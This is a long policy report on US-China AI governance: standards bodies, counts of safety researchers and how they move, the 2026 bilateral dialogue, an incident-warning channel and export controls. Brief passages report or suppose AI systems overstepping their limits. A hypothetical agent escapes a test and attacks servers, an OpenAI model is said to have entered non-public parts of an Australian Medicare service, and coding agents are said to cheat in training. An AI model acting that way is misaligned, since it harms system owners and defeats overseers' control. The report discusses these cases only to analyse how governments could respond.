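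The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose full members are governments, but companies can also join and submit proposals to its study groups. Many technical standards pass if nobody raises a serious objection during a comment period, but governments have the final say on standards that affect policy or regulation. ITU standards are voluntary, but countries with few testing laboratories often adopt them.

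Counts of proposals can overstate China's influence at the ITU. In 2019, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies had made every submission on surveillance technology standards over the previous three years. That is good evidence of Chinese interest and other countries' absence, but it doesn't show how many of the proposals became standards, how much other delegates changed them, or whether anyone used the resulting standards.

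Counts of this kind give a glossary the same weight as a test that regulators might require, and a company can raise its total by splitting one idea into several proposals. A count of international proposals would also miss the Model Context Protocol, which spread without a vote in either body. It would be more useful to follow a text from first draft to final version, see whose wording survived, and find which laws and products refer to it.

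### Shanghai's organization and Washington's answer

China wants the UN at the center of AI governance. In July 2025, the World AI Conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the plan's measures include sharing information about threats, safety guidelines for open-source communities, and platforms for safety tests whose results other countries would accept. The plan also calls for faster work on standards at the ITU, ISO and IEC. But the central government did not issue the plan directly, and nobody publicly named an agency to carry it out.

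Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organization at the same event. A year later, on July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China is also promoting the UN's role. The new organization, however, is outside the UN system, although it follows the purposes of the UN Charter (Caixin Global, 2026).

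The ministry lists the organization's aims as cooperation, global governance and the safe development of AI, but doesn't mention technical standards. TC260's Framework 3.0 does, naming the organization as a platform for coordinating governance rules and technical standards. If enough of the organization's members participated in SC 42 and voted together, they could block drafts there. Membership in the Shanghai organization doesn't commit them to do so, and national standards bodies often listen to their own industries.

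The United States has rejected this approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control". American officials still want to lead the international standards bodies, which is compatible with rejecting global governance because the standards are voluntary and companies can do much of the drafting.

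Washington has also formed its own groups, including Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 with seven countries and now has 25 signatories. Another 35 countries signed an American AI Opportunity Statement, and the State Department drafted a letter warning them against "duplicative initiatives". The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the letter had not yet been sent and didn't name China or its organization, which has kept gaining members.

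The division isn't complete. On September 2, 2026, innovation ministers from the Group of 20, including China's representatives, agreed on a statement about emerging technologies. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the beginning of an American answer to the Shanghai organization. Because China agreed to it, the statement is a poor example of a rival bloc, but it may show that Washington can get broad support for policies that favor innovation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that a State Department official has also seen "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on some harms.

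### Markets, values and shared tests

Companies have good commercial reasons to compete over standards. A company whose design becomes the standard already has a working product, while its rivals may have to redesign theirs or pay to license patents. World Trade Organization rules strengthen this advantage by generally requiring governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A standard adopted at ISO can therefore affect sales in countries that took no part in writing it.

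Standards can also contain political choices. A foreign regulator that copied China's chatbot requirements in full would adopt a list of risks with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. American standards aren't politically neutral either. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The practical effects are very different, because NIST's framework is voluntary, while the Chinese list affects whether a company can launch a product.

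This argument for competition is much weaker for methods of measuring dangerous abilities. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a cyberattack on each independent attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. One that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report

1 − (1 − 0.10)^10 ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. If the first laboratory is in Beijing and the second in Washington, officials could mistake a difference in method for a difference in the models. A shared standard could fix the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit and the scoring rule. Each government could still choose its own limit for acceptable risk and test separately for whatever political content it wants to control.

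Support for this kind of work extends beyond China. Caixin Global reports that in Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for mutually recognized standards on model testing and risk identification. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the United States and China share, within limits, their best practices for detecting dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks.

Accepting each other's results would be harder than agreeing on a method. A government might exaggerate the safety of its own companies' models, and detailed test questions about weapons or software flaws could help an attacker. Developers could also train their models on any questions that became public. The two sides could avoid some of these problems by sharing the procedure and keeping the most dangerous questions private. Testers in both countries could then try the procedure on an open-weight model they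 can already download, such as Kimi K3, and compare scores without giving each other access to secret models.

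## Training, attracting and keeping safety researchers

China now employs more of the world's leading AI researchers than the United States does, judging by who publishes at the field's largest conference. There appears to be no census of AI safety researchers by country, only rough estimates, and the best studies of who moves between the two countries cover AI researchers in general.

### How analysts count AI researchers

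The think tank MacroPolo, which closed in 2025, started the best-known count of top AI researchers in 2020. It used researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a conference that rejects about three quarters of submissions, to represent the top fifth of AI researchers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) used a random sample of 186 papers from the 2022 conference. MacroPolo's staff looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, and recorded where each had earned their first and highest degrees and where they worked.

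MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for national origin, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan counts as American. It counts a researcher in Tencent's American office as working in the United States and records separately that the employer is Chinese.

Two teams have repeated the exercise for the 2025 conference. The Economist sampled 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 authors, 40% of the total, for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* Most of the earlier figures below appear in Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

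| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) | 2025 (The Economist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% | About 50% |
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 34% | 32% |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 41% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | 37% | 57–58% | 69% | 68% |

Small differences between these figures mean little. Carnegie's own figures for 2022 are 46% for the United States and 27% for China, so analysts evidently classify some people differently. There is also sampling error. If each paper counts as one observation, because co-authors often work in the same place, the margin of error in percentage points is at most

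margin = 100 × 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of papers. For MacroPolo's 186 papers that gives 7 points, the margin it published. For The Economist's 600 papers it gives 4 points, and the margin for the difference between two countries' shares is between 6 and 7. The Economist's five-point Chinese lead could therefore be due to chance. Carnegie's seven-point lead comes from a much larger sample, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the sample was representative.

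The bigger problem is who submits papers. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while much of America's best talent works in secretive companies. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, but in the magazine's analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5, only 15% of the 483 listed contributors had any Chinese degree. That list also includes marketing and design staff, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

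Counts of all active researchers have the opposite weakness, because they include people far from the frontier. Counts for the same year also differ. *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that the data company Digital Science counted 30,000 active AI researchers in China in 2024. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) covers a second report, which put the 2024 figure at 52,000.

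### Who stays and who returns

Most Chinese researchers who were already established in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked or studied at an American institution. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. The 10 included Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to found Moonshot AI. He counts the same as a junior professor in these figures, although his company's Kimi models are now among the strongest in China.

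A study of DeepSeek seems to show the opposite. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers behind the company's first five papers. About a quarter had American ties, and nearly 70% of that group were by then working in China. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 researchers. Most of the 80 with any American affiliation are in China.

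The two results are compatible because the samples differ. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and counted how many left, while Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked on DeepSeek's models. A Tsinghua graduate who went to Stanford and then joined OpenAI would normally not be in Zegart and Johnston's data. Their study is good evidence that American training helped DeepSeek, but it can't show what share of American-trained researchers go home.

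It also shows that DeepSeek drew heavily on researchers who had trained and worked only in China. Affiliations were known for 271 of the 356 researchers, and 145 of those 271, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share of all 356 would be 41% if the 85 people with missing records had all studied or worked abroad, and 65% if none had.

Fewer Chinese graduates now leave China, which probably matters more to the United States than the departure of Chinese researchers already there. The share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China also rose, from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Economist.

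The United States still attracts far more researchers from China than it loses to China. Carnegie counted 30 Chinese-trained researchers working in the United States for every American-trained one in China, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio includes everyone who has ever moved, even 20 years ago, so it would change only slowly even if a much larger share of this year's graduates stayed in China.

### How many people work on safety

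None of these studies counts safety researchers separately. The most widely used headcount is global and includes only organizations that describe their work as AI safety. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* gives its 2025 results as about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in governance and policy. It also cites the careers organization 80,000 Hours, whose estimate of "several thousand people" includes researchers at major companies and universities.

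The first definition suits the American field, where many safety researchers work for specialized nonprofits. It would miss most of the field in China. For example, it would exclude a Tsinghua professor whose students test agents for deception, because a university is not considered a safety organization.

Counts of Chinese groups are more useful, though they don't include the number of people in each group. *The State of AI Safety in China* identified 11 key research groups in 2024, and Concordia AI had counted 28 by 2026. That growth is consistent with the rise in papers, from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes. For companies, the only figure is CMLKevin and Sun's estimate of 5 to 10 people per developer.

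Another approach is to start from all AI researchers and apply the share of papers that concern safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's totals and growth rates imply that safety made up about 2% of Chinese AI papers in 2024 and 5% of American ones. If safety researchers publish at the same rate as everyone else, then

China: 2% of 30,000 to 52,000 = 600 to 1,040

United States: 5% of fewer than 30,000 = fewer than 1,500

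The American figure is an upper limit. It relies on Digital Science's finding that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. It also leaves out company staff who don't publish, and they may be the most important part of the American field.

| Estimate | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Research & Resources*, 2025 | Full-time staff of self-described safety organizations, worldwide | 600 technical, 500 governance |
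| 80,000 Hours | People working on major AI risks, including at companies and universities | Several thousand |
| Concordia AI, 2026 | Key Chinese groups in frontier AI safety | 28 groups |
| CMLKevin and Sun, 2026 | Alignment and harm reduction staff at main Chinese companies | 5–10 per company |
| Calculation from paper shares | Equivalent full-time researchers, safety broadly defined | China 600–1,040; United States under 1,500 |

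A better count would take fairly little work. Analysts could take papers already labeled as safety research, list everyone who wrote at least three in the past three years, and record where they studied and where they work now, as MacroPolo did. Repeating this every two years would also show who had moved.

### Two routes into the field

In the United States, many newcomers enter through a fellowship. One of the best known, MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs participants with an experienced researcher for a few months. Some work on policy, including Kristy Loke, a MATS research fellow who wrote about China's AI governance with Graylin and colleagues. Constellation in Berkeley runs a similar program, Astra, alongside its shared offices, so a fellow may work near people from several possible employers. Fellows usually go on to a job at a nonprofit or an AI company, though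 some start an organization instead, such as Apollo Research, which grew out of MATS.

MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. That figure doesn't show how many would have done so anyway, and the share may be lower for less selective programs.

Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet together they will train about 2,000 to 2,500 people worldwide in 2026, several times the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 headcount. Some fellows attend more than one program or already have jobs in the field, but there still aren't enough positions for everyone. Employers mainly lack senior people who can supervise newcomers, so a visa rule that keeps out one experienced researcher could also leave several juniors without places.

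In China, safety researchers usually seem to start in a professor's research group. A doctoral student publishes on jailbreaks or agent safety, perhaps with Shanghai AI Laboratory or a company, and can later apply for a job there. This route doesn't depend on a donor, and a student who loses interest in safety still has an ordinary computer science degree. But a student whose professor doesn't work on safety has few other ways to enter the field.

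The university route also influences how researchers think about the subject. Cognitive Revolution reports that Labenz asked Chinese researchers whether traditional philosophy could guide an AI system's values. One professor replied that his generation were all engineers and hadn't really studied philosophy. Labenz found that the community preferred systems that reliably follow clear rules to systems with a character of their own. The professor who found it strange to discuss the probability of catastrophe over lunch hadn't read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario about runaway AI, because it was "too political". American fellowships expect participants to know such arguments. This may help participants spot unusual dangers, but it can also make opinions in the field more uniform.

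### What makes people move or stay

American visa policy has discouraged Chinese researchers since 2018, when proposed restrictions and long delays left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. A 2020 presidential order barred some graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, which employers file to hire skilled foreign workers. The fee, initially set to last one year, applied mainly to people hired from abroad, not to foreign students already in the country who changed their visa status.

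These measures apply to safety researchers but don't single them out. The $100,000 fee probably hurts safety research more than most parts of the field, because a nonprofit with 20 employees can't absorb it as easily as Google can. This is an inference from the size of the employers, not a measured effect.

China is trying to attract foreign scientists with a new visa and generous grants, but has had little success with AI researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). In AI safety, the clearest example of a foreigner moving to China is the European professor on the board of Tsinghua's new hub.

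The Economist reports that China's Qiming Plan, which recruits researchers from abroad, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma also cites the appeal of companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and what they pay. Chinese-born researchers who had recently returned to China told The Economist that good jobs and being near family outweighed long hours and fierce competition.

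Most of this attraction is weaker for safety researchers, since Chinese companies employ few of them. A safety researcher who wants to return to China would probably look first to a university or Shanghai AI Laboratory, where a recruitment grant could matter more than a company salary.

**Suspicion and screening.** In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Several engineers and researchers also told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched electronic devices. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had tightened their vetting of staff because of concerns about Chinese espionage.

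Screening is likely to affect safety researchers because some of the most sensitive safety work, which tests whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a network, uses classified information. Security clearances generally require American citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who can study alignment at Berkeley would have little chance of joining the National Security Agency's cyber tests. Much safety research, including most published work on interpretability, requires no clearance.

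In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Such limits could stop a DeepSeek engineer from attending a safety workshop there, even to discuss only published work.

They evidently don't apply to everyone in the field, since Maxwell reported that a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI in October 2026. But Concordia AI doesn't build frontier models, so its visit is weak evidence of what staff at the leading developers are allowed to do. A record of which Chinese companies' employees attend safety meetings abroad would be better evidence.

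### When safety staff resign

American companies can also lose safety researchers who stay in the country. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, publicly warning of human extinction and accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Yoshua Bengio then published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

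The resignations are good evidence of a serious dispute but weak evidence about retention, which is measured as a rate. A company with 100 safety researchers and normal turnover of 15% a year would lose 15 of them annually even if nobody had a complaint. Two well-known departures can't show whether safety staff leave more often than capabilities staff. Discontent seems to extend beyond those who quit, since the page carrying Thorbecke's column describes pressure at both companies from employees reportedly worried about unreleased models.

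Bengio's advice makes most sense if safety staff have little influence inside a company and their presence mainly reassures the public. If they can still delay a release or fix a safeguard, they lose a lot by leaving, because outsiders usually can't examine a model before launch. Whether leaving is right may differ between someone who writes public reports and someone who decides whether a model passes its tests.

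A safety researcher who resigns from an American company can often continue the same research at a nonprofit, so the country doesn't lose a safety researcher. Researchers at Chinese companies have fewer places to go because China has no comparable nonprofits. That could make Chinese companies' safety teams look more stable even if their members are no happier.

### What a country loses when a researcher leaves

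Losing a safety researcher to the other country may hurt a country less than losing a capabilities researcher, because it still benefits from more of the safety researcher's work. If a researcher moves to Beijing and publishes a better way to detect deceptive agents, American companies can use it. Many Americans use Chinese open-weight models, so they also benefit if the researcher makes one safer. A capabilities researcher who moves there may instead help a competitor catch up and keep the details secret.

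The loss to the home country can be written as

loss = v × (1 − s) + r

where v is the value of the person's work to the home country, s is the share of that value it still receives after the move, and r is the harm from strengthening a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 10 for both researchers. If s is 0.7 and r is 0 for the safety researcher, the loss is 3. If s is 0.3 and r is 4 for the capabilities researcher, the loss is 11. For safety work, r could even be negative, because an accident or attack involving a Chinese model could also harm Americans.

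A safety researcher might also achieve more in China than in the United States, because one hire enlarges a Chinese company's team of five by a fifth but barely changes the size of a large American team. But the researcher would need authority over how the company trains and releases its models.

The main objection is that the same people often work on both safety and capabilities. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as alignment research and helped turn language models into popular products. Shanghai AI Laboratory trained SafeWork-R1 to be both safer and more capable. Someone who stops a coding agent from cheating in training also makes it better at coding. Researchers who test for dangerous abilities learn how to bring them out, which would also help an attacker.

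Employees who leave also take what they know about their former employer. An interpretability researcher from Anthropic may never have worked on capabilities but could still know how the company trains its strongest models. That person's move to a Chinese developer could harm the United States nearly as much as the loss of a capabilities researcher. A professor who studies open-weight models and publishes everything would take few secrets, so the harm depends more on what the person has had access to than on whether their job title includes "safety".

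## Official talks and restrictions between the two governments

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have published almost nothing about how the channel would work. Over the next two months, China proposed export controls on AI technology and the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. Both countries generally avoid restricting published research, but neither seems to exempt research because it is about safety.

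### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with this affirmation.

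The commitment still allows many uses of AI. A president could make the final decision personally but base it on an AI system's mistaken warning of incoming missiles. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, one of several Chinese experts whose views the newsletter collected, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He proposes agreed red lines and more detailed risk assessments, and he wants Britain, France and Russia to join the commitment.

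For two years after Geneva, the governments held no formal talks on AI risks. They agreed to resume them when President Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026. China's announcement included no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as criminal groups. That would be hard to achieve without discussing open-weight models.

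Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. American and Chinese officials discussed AI on the weekend of September 19–20, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations. Beforehand, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*). The ministry didn't describe what the two sides had discussed.

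Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on September 26 both governments announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit overall. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management seemed meant to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

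Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke reports. The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent described a more specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then said it should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first rule but might not break the second. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no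 written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. A week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Both governments had put their 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons in writing, though it covered much less.

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of AI talks due in November. On November 24, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as set for that month. The Shenzhen meeting may have been intended as that round, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. But the two presidents had only an hour to cover trade, Iran and AI, almost certainly too little time to compare methods for testing models. Their next meeting should be in Miami in mid-December.

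### Two accounts of the same agreement

The September announcements are nearly identical except for what they call the technology. The table draws on China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and the White House text quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American agenda comes from Bessent's November 10 speech, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

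| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Expected agenda | Testing advanced models before release; keeping human judgment in command | Not in the official summary |

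The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry still wrote "AI". The difference doesn't matter if the American term is only a new name for AI. But if American officials take it to mean only the most advanced systems, they might not report an attack that used an older model, even though Chinese officials would expect them to.

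Beijing has been silent about testing models before release, but it may still be willing to discuss it. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supported exchanging evaluation methods, but warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into a review system designed by the United States. China might therefore accept an exchange of methods even if it does not accept American inspection of its models.

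The most detailed Chinese description of the agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. In a post republished in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian says that time was short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. It suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behavior is a serious loss of control, then settle the rules for reporting incidents. It also calls for more countries to have a say in AI governance.

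That last proposal is the hardest to reconcile with American policy. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The Trump administration wants a bilateral arrangement that doesn't lead to global rules. The two governments could build the incident channel without settling this disagreement, because they don't need other countries' approval to warn each other.

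### How an incident channel would work

If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test and started breaking into American servers, the Americans would see an attack coming from China and have to decide whether the Chinese government had ordered it. Beijing could help by quickly warning them what the agent was and how to block it. Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the problem for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

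Several things would have to happen before and after such a warning, and the governments have publicly explained very few of them.

| Step | What would happen | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer or a victim notices the incident | Whether the channel covers attacks by people using AI, or only systems that act on their own |
| Report at home | The company tells its own government | Which companies must report, and how quickly |
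| Decision | Officials judge whether the incident is serious enough | The threshold, and who applies it |
| Alert | One government contacts the other | Who staffs the channel, the deadline and the information to include |
| Response | The other government checks its networks and replies | Any duty to answer, help or hold back from retaliating |
| Follow-up | Both sides record what happened | What happens if a government fails to report |

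Any alert between the two governments can only be as fast as the incident reports it depends on. California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but a model that misbehaves without disrupting a network might not count. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, so a channel that relied on the developer to report it would have been late.

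Bessent has said that each government would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. The need for notice is less clear when an incident affects a third country. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. China had no immediate need to know about an American model entering an Australian system, but Chinese officials might still want a warning if the same model could enter their systems in the same way.

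The threshold matters because too many alerts could be as harmful as too few. Suppose one country has 500 AI incidents in a year, 5 of which threaten the other. A strict rule that catches 4 of those 5 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce about 14 alerts, more than a quarter of them important. A looser rule that catches all 5 but wrongly flags 20% of the rest would produce 104 alerts, only about one in 20 of them important. Officials who received two alerts a week, nearly all of them irrelevant, might stop reading them closely.

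A warning also has to be believable. A government that had ordered an attack could claim that an agent had escaped, so the recipient would want evidence, such as the addresses of the servers the agent was using. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. That might be enough to block the agent, though probably not to prove that nobody had sent it.

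Even a well-staffed channel can fail if one side won't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defense chiefs. In September 2026, the two militaries agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. Officials will have to decide which channel to use when an AI incident looks like a military attack.

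### Trade officials in charge

Diplomats and national security officials ran the Geneva talks, but economic officials have led those in 2026. Bessent speaks for the American side, and his counterpart in the trade talks is Vice Premier He Lifeng. The Chinese commerce ministry says follow-up work will also go through the trade mechanism, though the foreign ministry still announces the leaders' agreements.

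This probably helped the talks start. The trade negotiators already met often and could get decisions from their presidents, whereas the Geneva group met once. But neither the Treasury nor the Chinese commerce ministry tests frontier models. A proposal to compare tests for cyberattacks would have to go from the Treasury to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and probably to the National Security Agency. In China, it would need support from the CAC or the industry ministry, and then from an institute able to run the tests. Any of these bodies could delay it.

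The US Commerce Department and the Chinese commerce ministry also write the export controls, so each would be deciding what to share with a country from which it is trying to withhold technology. A quarrel over tariffs or soybeans could also interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A separate technical group with its own meeting dates would be less exposed to such quarrels.

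### Talks outside government

Scientists, scholars and former officials kept meeting while the governments weren't talking. Such meetings are often called Track 2 diplomacy, as opposed to Track 1 talks between governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 as part of another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

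People in these discussions can raise ideas that their governments aren't ready to propose. In May 2026, Xiao Qian called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested narrow projects instead, such as scenario exercises that the countries could run separately or together, shared definitions, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later, the governments agreed to a way to communicate about incidents. They may not have taken the idea from her, since several experts had made similar proposals and American officials were also interested in incident notifications.

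Unofficial meetings also let officials send messages. Wang Yi made his October remarks about global rules to two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman. That month, Brookings hosted a discussion of practical steps for the new official dialogue. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered the discussion for Chinese and foreign readers.

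Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could begin building trust with China while Washington moved slowly. California has signed nonbinding climate agreements with Chinese ministries, and it already collects incident reports from AI developers. It could share lessons from past incidents. But a state can't conclude a treaty or speak for the federal government in a crisis.

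These participants can work out definitions and test procedures in advance, though they cannot commit a government or order a company to open its records. This preparation would save time for officials, who have so far had little time for AI.

### What each country restricts

The United States mainly restricts China's access to computing power. Since October 2022, American companies have needed licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The government has changed the limits several times. In November 2026, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the best one China could buy with a license. He also said that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chip industry.

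On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers. Chinese organizations have been able to get around the limits by renting computing power there.

American controls can also apply to models. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The action against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026 showed that the government could still restrict individual models.

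China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but does not restrict foreigners from using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until it adopts a final list, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

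| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Advanced chips and rented computing power | AI technologies, including some models and agents |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force, tightened in November | Draft, with advance registration |
| Published research | Generally outside the controls | Exempt if already public |
| New open-weight models | No general license requirement | Simplified licensing for restricted technology |

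The commerce ministry said one aim of its draft was to prevent misuse. The draft's treatment of online access fits that aim, because the company keeps control of the model. Its lighter treatment of open-source exports fits less well, because open weights would be the obvious thing to review most strictly if misuse were the main concern. The ministry seems to care at least as much about protecting Chinese know-how while keeping the open releases that have made Chinese models popular abroad.

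Even a simplified license could let Chinese officials ask for safety tests before a company publishes new weights. Whether they would ask is unknown, and a ministry that promotes exports may prefer to approve applications quickly.

### How the controls affect safety research

Both countries' exemptions depend mainly on whether work is public, not on whether its purpose is safety. A published paper can cross the border freely whether it explains how to detect deceptive agents or how to train a stronger agent.

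Chip controls apply to both safety and capabilities research, but many safety experiments need far fewer chips than training a frontier model does. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter uses one byte. A common type of server has eight H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, enough to hold the whole model. A Chinese university could study a large open-weight model on one of these servers, while a company training such a model from scratch would need thousands of chips. Limits on renting chips abroad would hurt safety researchers most if the limits made no allowance for small jobs.

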